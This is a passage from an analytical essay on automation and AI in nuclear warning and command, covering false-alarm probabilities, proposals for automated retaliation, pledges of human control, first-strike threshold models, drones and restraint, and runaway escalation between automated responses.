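How far anyone should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

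The numerator counts alarms on days with an attack, and the denominator counts all alarms. Suppose *p* is one in a million in quiet times. Over 100 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms, or roughly 1 per cent, would therefore be real.

Suppose that in a severe crisis *p* rises to one in 100. In 10,000 such days there would again be 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about one false alarm. An alarm would now be about 99 per cent likely to be real, although the equipment had not changed. An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 times out of 100 in quiet times but wrong 99 times out of 100 in the crisis.

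A daily chance of 1 per cent is high but perhaps not absurd. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the 13-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. That works out to 3 to 5 per cent a day, though he meant war in general, not a surprise nuclear attack.

Leaders have to guess *p*, and in a crisis fear influences their guess. A leader who puts the daily chance of attack at one in 100 will be 99 per cent sure that an alarm is real. If the true chance is one in 10,000, he should be only 50 per cent sure, and if it is still one in a million, the alarm is almost certainly false. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, because rivals fly more aircraft and jam more signals, and because officers may lower the threshold for an alarm to avoid missing an attack. If false alarms become ten times as frequent, about one crisis alarm in 11 will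 be false even if the leader's estimate of one in 100 is correct.

Checking a warning against a second sensor helps greatly in peacetime. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellites and its errors are independent of theirs. In quiet times, the chance that an attack is under way after a satellite warning rises from 1 to 99 per cent if the radar also reports missiles, and falls to about one in 10,000 if it reports none. In the crisis, the chance is still about 50 per cent if the radar reports none, because an attack is now likely enough that a miss by the radar is as probable as a false alarm from the satellites. The check that ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980 would then do little to show whether the warning was real. The sensors' errors are also not independent if their data pass through the same faulty computer.

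### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States might need an automated response of its own. They thought faster weapons left the president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order. They proposed AI software that, in a passage Klare quotes, "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" using responses officials had set beforehand.

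Under this proposal, people would still choose the response, but with time to think, as a naval crew does when it sets the limits of a gun's automatic mode. An enemy who knew that killing the president could not prevent retaliation would also have less reason to try.

General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for AI, was one of the department's keenest supporters of military AI. When asked that September about the claim that America needed such a system, he answered, "No. We do not." Klare objects that engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks to train or test the system. Simulations can supply examples but cannot reliably predict how leaders will behave. He adds that an enemy might deceive or hack the software, and that programs are poor at judging intent, such as whether troops are moving to attack or just rotating.

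The false alarm rate is an even more serious problem. A system that responded to every alarm in the earlier example would start a nuclear war by mistake about once in 27 years. Requiring two independent sensors to agree would in theory reduce this to once in about 270,000 years. But the faults of 1979 and 1980 were in the computers that processed and passed on the warnings, so a response system that relied on those computers would have received the false reports regardless of the number of sensors.

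Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, is safer against false alarms because it requires signs of nuclear explosions on the ground. None of the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would have met that condition. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that could respond in the short time an attack allows, so it would presumably have to act on less evidence.

The proposal also overstates the need for speed. Submarines can retaliate after a surprise attack, and a president can name in advance who may give the order if he dies. These measures do not save the silo missiles, and a successor may be hard to reach under attack, but the measures preserve most of the deterrent effect without letting software start a war. A government that doubts its ability to retaliate may be tempted to strike first, so protecting submarines and communications may also reduce that temptation.

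### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, roughly 20 metres long, that carries a nuclear warhead. Russian television showed a drawing of it in 2015, apparently by accident, and Vladimir Putin announced the weapon in 2018. In October 2025 he said Russia had successfully tested one, launching it from a submarine and starting its reactor. Russian reports give it a range of about 10,000 kilometres, enough to cross an ocean and attack a port.

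Poseidon does little to shorten anyone's decision time. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would need 100 hours to travel its full range. That is much too slow for a surprise attack on silos, but fast enough for a retaliatory strike on a coastal city. Putin presents Poseidon as a way around American missile defences. Having such a second-strike weapon could in principle make Russia less anxious to fire early.

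Poseidon's autonomy also creates a risk that Russia could not stop an attack it had launched by mistake. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a torpedo deep under the ocean would probably have to navigate by itself and might be unable to receive an order to stop. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled either, but they land within about half an hour. If Russia launched Poseidon because of a false warning, its leaders might discover the mistake days before the explosion and still be unable to prevent it. Russia has disclosed little about how the torpedo steers or whether a crew can recall it. A person would presumably still order the launch, so Russia could deploy Poseidon without breaking a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use.

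### Promises of human control

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists promises of human control over nuclear use, or similar statements, from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

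Biden and Xi's statement echoes the 2022 text, according to *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), but it covers less. The word "informing" in the 2022 text can include the warnings and analysis that reach a leader, while Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. Their statement still mattered because it publicly committed the leaders of two rival nuclear powers to the same principle.

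The other promises also vary. The US Congress said in the fiscal 2025 defence law that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, and senators have since proposed a prohibition. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them. China's white paper of November 2025 gives humans the "ultimate responsibility" for weapons. Russia stated in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it had earlier opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they lack a clear legal definition. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the United Nations that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *India says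 decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

Governments have been less willing to accept a common text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports the vote on a 2025 resolution that demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The resolution covers the whole command system, so it goes further than a promise about the final decision.

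A joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command seemed possible in late 2026. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three governments were discussing such limits before their leaders met in Shenzhen, and that Russia was wary of formal restrictions. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders agreed a declaration on 19 November that repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. The newspaper's account of the declaration mentions no pledge on AI in nuclear command.

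Donald Trump and Xi also met separately. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement Bessent described appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Until one of them does, Bessent's account is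 evidence only of a shared intention.

Most of these promises also do not cover the software that shapes a decision before anyone makes it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) describes AI as speeding up decisions and improving warning and targeting in nuclear-related systems, while states remain unclear about what they mean by human control. Suppose a program combines satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports, puts the chance of an attack at 95 per cent and offers the president three responses. He picks one with two minutes left. He has made the decision himself, as Biden and Xi promised, but a machine supplied the warning, the probability and the options. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that such lists of options may omit creative solutions that people would have found.

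Data from a conventional war could also affect such an estimate. General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the American military, said that the Pentagon's new command network for all its forces and its nuclear command system were "intertwined". Klare fears that reports from a conventional battle could therefore alter the nuclear system's assessment of the threat. If software raises its estimate of *p* because conventional fighting has intensified, it will calculate a much higher probability of nuclear attack from the same satellite signal. That reasoning could be correct, but the president would need to know how much of the 95 per cent came from the sensors and how much from the program's prior estimate.

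Some states want promises that also cover the steps before a launch decision. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons warned about AI in early warning systems and in command and control, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference.

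A government could keep its promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans and still start a war by mistake. If Brzezinski had reached Carter with the false warning and Carter had ordered a launch, a human would have been in control throughout. Officers prevented this because they had time to check the warning on their screens against satellite and radar data. Neither the 2022 text nor the Biden–Xi statement commits governments to a minimum decision time or to giving leaders sensor data they can check separately from the software's conclusion.

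## How speed and fewer soldiers at risk change the decision to use force

A leader who cannot check a warning still has to judge whether waiting is more dangerous than attacking. Automation affects that judgement because it makes surprise attacks faster and more likely to disarm the other side. It also lets governments attack without risking their own soldiers. This may make them more willing to use force, though they may also be readier to overlook the loss of a weapon.

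### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it. He described a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of the other's fear makes an attack more likely.

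Suppose two rival governments each see a 20 per cent chance that the other is planning to attack. Suppose also that one in five governments with no such plan would strike first if they faced a 20 per cent risk of attack. Each government then has to add the chance that the other will attack out of fear, which is a fifth of the remaining 80 per cent, or 16 percentage points. The risk is now 36 per cent, although neither has moved any troops. Both can repeat this reasoning with the higher figure, so the estimate may rise again. It soon levels off if few more governments would strike at 36 per cent than at 20.

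### A threshold for striking first

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how afraid a government must be before attacking looks better than waiting. Let *P* be the value of peace to that government, *F* the value of the outcome if it strikes first, and *S* the value if the rival strikes first. If *q* is the government's estimate of the probability that the rival will attack, waiting is worth on average

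(1 − *q*)*P* + *qS*,

and striking is worth *F*. Striking is therefore better when

*q* > (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*).

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. With *P* = 0, *F* = −60 and *S* = −100, the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6, so the government attacks only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 per cent. If automation helps it destroy more of the rival's weapons in a first strike, and *F* rises to −30, the threshold falls to 0.3. The government in the previous example, which put the chance at 36 per cent, would wait if the threshold were 0.6 but attack if it were 0.3.

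A low threshold also makes doubtful warnings more dangerous. Suppose a report leaves a leader 50 per cent sure that an attack is coming. He waits if his threshold is 60 per cent but attacks if it is 30 per cent, and half of such attacks start a war over a false report. Ellsberg warned that when the critical risk is low, an attack could seem a rational response to ambiguous signs "of the sort generated periodically by any warning system".

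His main remedy was to make retaliatory weapons harder to destroy, for example by putting missiles on submarines, so that a rival would gain little by striking first. If the rival's payoff from a first strike is −90, its threshold is 0.9. If striking first is as bad as being struck, the threshold is 1, and the rival prefers to wait even when it is certain of an attack. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* likewise called for forces that could survive and would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory".

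New weapons on one side can lower both sides' thresholds. Ellsberg's example was a plan to station unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have been useful in an American first strike, but a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground. In the numerical example, the new weapons lower their owner's threshold from 0.6 to 0.3. The rival's payoff from being struck first also worsens, say from −100 to −120, which lowers its threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. The rival also has more reason to expect an attack, which raises its *q*.

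### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single decision-maker who can compare the values of peace, victory and devastation and who chooses the option with the higher average value. In real governments, officials argue about how to value these outcomes and which option to choose. The model also gives a first strike the same value regardless of what the rival is doing, although an attack on missile silos achieves much less if the missiles have already been launched. The threshold therefore applies better when leaders fear that an attack is coming than when an alarm indicates that one has begun.

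Besides waiting or attacking, governments can disperse bombers, send submarines to sea or telephone their rival. Some of these steps reduce the damage from a surprise attack, but the rival may mistake them for preparations to strike.

The value of peace can change too. Ellsberg says that defeat in a limited war, lost allies or uprisings at home might make waiting less attractive. If peace is worth −20 instead of 0, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.6 to 0.5. He adds that deterrence can fail even when a government should prefer to wait, if leaders act on impulse, subordinates act without authority, or the estimates are wrong.

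Nobody can measure *F* or *S*, so the model is useful mainly for showing whether a new weapon makes a first strike more or less attractive. Automated defences can do either. If they reduce the harm from a surprise attack from −100 to −75, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and striking first becomes less attractive. But a defence too small to stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike. If it improves *F* from −60 to −20 and *S* only from −100 to −95, the threshold falls to about 0.21. The effect of the same interceptor therefore depends on whether it mainly protects the victim of a first strike or the attacker.

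### Cheap and fast conventional attacks

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons will give an advantage to whoever attacks first. They point to low cost, the absence of casualties on the attacker's side, and the difficulty of defending against a swarm that arrives from many directions. None of these would be new by itself, and they accept that governments do not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap, but they think the combination makes a first strike tempting. In the model, this means a less costly *F*.

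A small drone can carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that may be enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna, a sensor or an air intake. Altmann and Sauer concede that an attacker might have little confidence that it could disarm a nuclear power this way, but they think the mere possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous.

Ukraine later carried out an attack of roughly this kind. On 1 June 2025 it attacked Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, using drones that agents had smuggled into Russia and driven close to air bases in lorries. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia answered with large conventional attacks, but the escalation that Altmann and Sauer feared did not follow. The raid confirmed that cheap drones can damage part of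 a nuclear force. However, bombers parked in the open are the easiest part to attack, and Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles.

The danger is greater if an attack damages equipment that both conventional and nuclear forces use. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe an autonomous weapon that strikes a regional command post without anyone knowing that the post is linked to the enemy's nuclear command. Autonomous cyber software might similarly enter a sensitive nuclear network by accident. They also warn that a third party could anonymously use autonomous weapons to provoke two rivals. Each would then raise its estimate of *q* because of something the other had not done.

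Fast conventional weapons can also put pressure on nuclear decisions before anyone attacks a nuclear target. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may plan to launch on warning or let subordinates decide whether to launch, because it fears it won't have time to decide later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence. He accepts that this argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

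### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Nuclear strategists worry most that software will find the weapons a state has hidden for retaliation. Drones could watch for missile launchers that move by road, while programs combine the drones' pictures with satellite images and radio signals. Sensors in narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines.

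But after finding a launcher, the attacker still has to hit it. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a weapon arrives 12 minutes after the last sighting. By then the launcher could be anywhere within eight kilometres, an area of about 200 square kilometres, although it probably has to stay near a road. The attacker must therefore keep tracking the launcher and correct the weapon's course in flight, and do this for every launcher at once.

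The attacker must also succeed almost every time. If a state has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, ten survive on average. Even at 99 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives, and one missile can destroy a city. Horowitz thinks an attacker would probably hesitate because so much could go wrong against an enemy who is trying to hide.

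Submarines are even harder to find. Underwater drones small enough to build in large numbers have little power for their engines and sensors, and seawater limits how they can report what they detect. Horowitz expects that searching even narrow waters would require so many sensors that progress in batteries and miniature electronics would matter as much as better software. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes the dispute as unresolved because some experts expect new sensors to make nuclear submarines nearly obsolete.

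Even a weapon that cannot reliably find the missiles may alarm their owner. The same article argues that Chinese and Russian strategists tend to assume the worst about American capabilities, so even modest progress in tracking could increase their fear of a disarming attack. American assurances would do little to reduce that fear, since no government can prove that it will never use a tracking system for a first strike. The United States could then face a rival with a lower threshold for using force and still be unable to disarm it.

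### Whether speed takes time away or gives it back

Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, warns that machines could fight too fast for commanders to understand what is happening or stop it. Leaders who believe they must use their weapons or lose them would then take greater risks. Altmann and Sauer point out that officers had minutes to expose the false alarms of the Cold War, but two groups of armed drones close to each other might have only a fraction of a second. They add that the drones' software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket.

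Horowitz replies that faster machines can also give leaders more time to decide. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, a leader has longer to deliberate and is less likely to act on a false warning. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgements and slower, deliberate ones.

The time software can save depends on which step it speeds up. In the earlier outline of a Russian missile attack, satellites and computers take about two minutes, and officers and commanders take another eight. Better recognition software could save perhaps a minute. Any larger saving would have to come from the human checks, which exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

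Detecting a threat from farther away gives a crew more time to decide than processing the same data faster. The warship in the first example had 40 seconds to decide after detecting a missile at 24 kilometres. If a network of sensors let it track the missile from 36 kilometres, it would gain another 40 seconds. Cutting detection and identification from ten seconds to five would gain only five. Horowitz's argument is therefore stronger for low-flying missiles, which older radars detect late, than for ballistic missiles that satellites already detect within a minute or so.

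He also doubts that leaders will give up control. He argues that leaders want to make decisions about escalation themselves and armed forces want weapons that work, so warnings about automatic war often assume that governments will act against their own interests.

Competition could weaken that resistance. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than humans could react, but he conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to delegate. Horowitz calls Russia a large exception because of its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon.

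Horowitz expects states to accept more risk from automation when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. A government that fears losing its weapons in the first hour may prefer a fast but unreliable system to none, while one that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to trust unproven software with warning or launch. Johnson predicts much the same and names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia as the states most likely to be tempted by such systems. He and Horowitz differ mainly over how many governments will feel insecure enough to take the risk.

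The type of government may matter as well. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, who might refuse a launch order or turn their weapons on the regime. Horowitz argues that automation could therefore appeal to them, since it leaves fewer people in control of the missiles. The democratic nuclear powers, by contrast, regularly praise their professional soldiers as the key to their success. The tendency is plausible, but Horowitz has no cases of AI in nuclear command with which to test it.

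Horowitz also thinks the danger will change as people gain experience with a new technology. At first, enthusiasm leads them to trust it too much. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, as when Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. Too little trust can also be dangerous in a crisis, because officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Later, expectations come closer to what the technology can do. He thinks the risk is greatest when a military is enthusiastic enough to install a system that still has serious faults.

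It is hard to learn from experience how far to trust nuclear warning software. Drivers find out within days how far they can trust a navigation program, because they see whether they have arrived. Operators of a nuclear warning system could learn that the software rarely raises false alarms without ever finding out whether it would detect a real attack. This gives militaries a reason to keep such software in an advisory role for much longer than they would keep maintenance software in one.

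### When a promise of automatic retaliation deters

A threat to retaliate may fail to deter an attacker who hopes that surviving leaders will hold back, since firing back after their country has been destroyed would kill millions of people and save none of the victims. An automated response takes that decision away from the leaders.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if nobody retaliated and lose 100 if somebody did. If the probability of retaliation is *r*, the attack has an expected value of 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, which is positive only when *r* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Retaliation therefore does not have to be certain to deter the attack. Schelling called one version of this idea "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

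The example also shows that automatic retaliation may add little deterrence. If a state has submarines at sea and the attacker already puts the chance of retaliation at 50 per cent, using a machine to raise it to 100 per cent does not change the attacker's decision and adds the danger that the machine will fire by mistake. Automatic retaliation makes a difference when the attacker's estimate would otherwise be below 9 per cent, which is most likely if the victim has few weapons or a command system that one strike could destroy.

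A secret threat of retaliation does not deter an attacker, because he acts on how likely he thinks retaliation is. If he puts the chance at 5 per cent, he attacks, even if a hidden machine would certainly retaliate. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists the conditions for deterrence: both sides are rational, the adversary believes that the defender is able and willing to act, and the adversary has received and understood the threat. The Soviet Union failed to meet the last condition because it hid Perimeter, its retaliation system. The United States had also kept secret President Eisenhower's advance authorisation, in the late 1950s, for some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

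An announcement may not be enough either because, as Johnson points out, a state can hardly demonstrate such a system before a crisis. Outsiders cannot see whether the software is connected to the missiles, and a government has reason to bluff. It also has reason to hide how the system works, since an enemy who knew which sensors it used could attack or deceive them. If it reveals only that the system exists, a rival has only the government's word for it. Johnson thinks the resulting uncertainty might make an adversary more cautious but could equally make a crisis less stable.

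Deterrence also requires reassurance, because an adversary must believe that it will not be punished if it holds back. If a rival recalls its bombers to show that it wants to end a crisis, software could mistake the unusual movement for preparation for an attack. A rival that expects such mistakes has less reason to hold back. In Ellsberg's terms, peace is worth less to the rival, so its threshold for striking first falls.

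A marked minefield avoids most of these difficulties. Signs show soldiers where the mines are, the threat is easy to believe, and soldiers can avoid it by staying out. A rival cannot be sure of avoiding retaliation from a system that responds to a suspected nuclear attack, because it does not know which of its actions, or which fault in someone else's computer, will set the system off.

Delegating launch authority to officers has some of the same benefits and risks as delegating it to a machine. An attacker can no longer prevent retaliation by killing one leader, but more people can launch by mistake. If ten commanders each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly launching during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10 per cent.

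### Whether governments use force more readily with fewer soldiers at risk

A government considering force has to weigh how many of its own people are likely to die. Uncrewed weapons reduce that number, so many scholars expect leaders to use force more often. *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by giving the impression of lower risk.

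In Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg says a commander with two aircraft that can do roughly the same job might reason that it often makes sense to reduce the risk by sending the one without a crew. Drones can also be cheaper. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) compares a crewed American reconnaissance aircraft, which costs $17 million, with a similarly capable drone that costs just over $4 million. It also cites research in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft.

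Low risk to soldiers helped the Obama administration continue the American air campaign over Libya in 2011 without congressional approval. The War Powers Resolution limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without that approval. The administration told Congress that the law did not require it to end the campaign, which used both drones and crewed aircraft, partly because the operation involved no ground troops and exposed Americans to little risk.

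However, Lin-Greenberg notes that some studies find the public cares more about a war's aims and chance of success than about casualties. Leaders who reject a war because it would achieve nothing will not start it merely because they have drones. The claim that putting fewer soldiers at risk makes leaders more willing to use force is probably strongest for small, repeated strikes, where the expected benefit is modest and even one dead or captured pilot could outweigh it.

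Most of this evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. Altmann and Sauer extend it to autonomous weapons, which they expect to be faster and stealthier because they need no radio link. The extension seems reasonable with respect to the attacker's own casualties, since neither kind of drone has anyone on board. But a remote pilot can break off an attack, and leaders who value that control may hesitate to do without a pilot.

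Risking fewer people can also weaken a promise to defend an ally. Troops stationed on an ally's territory deter an attack partly because their deaths would make it hard for their government to stay out of the war. If drones replaced them, an attacker could hope to destroy the drones without drawing that government into the war.

### Lin-Greenberg's war games

Governments may use drones more readily and also react more calmly when they lose one. Lin-Greenberg calls the second effect "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that losing a drone seems less serious, so leaders feel less need to destroy the weapon that shot it down or to prove their resolve. He also argues that it causes less anger, and angry people tend to take more risks to punish.

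In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The contrast fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, but the jet was also far more valuable than the drone, and one of the two men on board died.

Lin-Greenberg ran a set of war games to separate the effect of the crew from such differences. He asked national security practitioners to respond to a crisis in which a rival had shot down an American military aircraft. He randomly assigned groups to otherwise identical scenarios in which the aircraft either had a crew or was a drone. He repeated the games with different participants and recorded their plans and reasons. He then checked the findings with a survey experiment on military officers.

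The results supported his theory. Participants who had lost a drone tended to retaliate less aggressively than those who had lost a crewed aircraft. Because only the crew varied, this is better evidence than the comparison of the two Russian losses, but the participants faced no voters, grieving families or real enemy. The games also began after the aircraft had been shot down, so they could not show whether drones make such incidents more common. An earlier abstract of Lin-Greenberg's study says that drones increase how often states use force but help limit escalation.

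This kind of restraint applies only to the side that has lost a machine. If an autonomous drone kills ten soldiers, their government has ten deaths to respond to, and the fact that the drone had no pilot doesn't give the government a reason to be calmer.

### The Global Hawk of June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it had been over international waters. Relations were already tense because President Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

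Trump ordered a strike on Iran and then cancelled it shortly before it was due to begin. He said about 150 people would have died, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he told reporters, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. Instead of the strike, the United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile systems, according to The Forge.

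The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft had no crew. Trump's explanation supports this, though he may have had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran. He had first ordered an attack, however, so losing a machine did not guarantee restraint. His response was different six months later, in December 2019, when a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq. American aircraft bombed the militia that the US government blamed for the attack. Protesters then stormed the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad, and on 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. This sequence fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, though the embassy attack makes the comparison imperfect.

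The Forge interprets the Global Hawk incident in the opposite way, arguing that Iran dared to shoot because nobody was on board. It calls this a moral hazard, meaning that people take greater risks when they expect to escape the consequences. An Iranian commander gave this interpretation some support when he said that Iran had chosen not to shoot down an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people on board. Both interpretations can be correct, since the lack of a crew may have made Iran more willing to fire and Trump more willing to let the loss pass.

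Two other cases that The Forge cites also give mixed evidence. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on it. The manoeuvre was reckless, but the United States did not retaliate with force. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and bombed the base that had launched it. The drone flight began that exchange, but Israel widened its attacks to Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus after Syrian missiles brought down a crewed Israeli F-16.

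Whether drones make wider wars more likely therefore depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates. Suppose rivals shoot down two crewed aircraft in ten years and each loss has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a wider conflict, which gives an expected 0.2 wider conflicts. If drones raise the number of shootdowns to ten and cut the chance for each to 1 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.1, but if they cut the chance only to 3 per cent, the expected number rises to 0.3. Lin-Greenberg's games provide evidence that drones reduce the danger of each incident, but researchers have no comparable estimate of how many extra incidents drones cause.

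## How automated responses on two sides can escalate

After Iran shot down the Global Hawk, President Trump had time to order a strike and then cancel it. If two armies instead automated their responses, each side's system would react to whatever the other's had just done. Some analysts fear that this would lead to a "flash war", a conflict that machines start or widen before people can step in. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the usual argument that autonomous weapons cause inadvertent escalation because they act so fast.

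### Ten rounds across a river

Suppose countries A and B face each other across a river. Each has radars that trace incoming shells back to the guns that fired them, and a computer that orders its guns to fire back. A's computer fires 1.2 shells for every shell it detects, and B's fires 1.1. Each army considers its rule a modest way to discourage the next attack. During an exercise, a gun crew in B misreads a map and fires ten shells into A's territory.

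A's guns reply with 12 shells, B's with about 13 and A's with about 16. If one reply from each side makes a round, every round multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32. More generally, if A answers with *a* times B's last action and B answers with *b* times A's, the force after *n* rounds is

(*a* × *b*)ⁿ

times what it was at the start. It grows whenever *a* × *b* is above 1. After ten rounds B is firing about 160 shells at a time, 16 times as many as in the original mistake, and the two sides have fired about 1,200 in all.

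If B's computer fires only 0.8 shells for each one it detects, each round multiplies the force by 0.96. After ten rounds, the force has fallen to about two-thirds of its starting level, and the exchange eventually dies out. B can stop the growth alone by keeping *b* below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, but its government would have to accept that A always fires more than B does. If both sides reply with exactly the force they received, the exchange neither grows nor ends.

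Replying with exactly equal force is hard. In a 2003 experiment, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues asked pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's finger with the same force they had just felt. The force rose quickly, because a push from someone else feels stronger than an equal push of one's own. Armies may make a similar mistake if they count their own losses more fully than the enemy's. Leaving people in charge of each reply therefore does not guarantee that *a* × *b* stays below 1.

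Simple pricing programs used by two Amazon booksellers did this in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one seller's program priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's. Slightly undercutting a rival is sensible, and so is charging more if the seller does not own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order, as Eisen suspected was the case. But together the two rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, and it passed $23 million before anyone intervened.

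### How long a round lasts

The booksellers' programs changed their prices about once a day, so someone had weeks to notice. Suppose an officer on the river needs 15 minutes to learn that the first shells were a mistake and get both sides to stop. If a round takes an hour, the officer succeeds before the first one ends. If it takes five minutes, three rounds pass and the force grows to 2.3 times its starting level. If it takes one minute, 15 rounds pass and the force grows to about 64 times its starting level.

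The rules are identical in all three cases. If people need time *T* to intervene and each round takes time *t*, the force grows by a factor of (*a* × *b*)^(*T*/*t*) before they succeed. Shortening each round by a few minutes can therefore matter more than a small change in either army's rule.

James Johnson, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that tension and short deadlines speed up such cycles of action and reaction. He adds that a government may mistake a threat made in response to its own behaviour for unprovoked malice. On the river, each side would then believe it was only answering the other. His argument is conceptual, and he acknowledges that some of the techniques he worries about, such as disinformation in a nuclear crisis, are untested.

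### Delay, false counts and hidden rules

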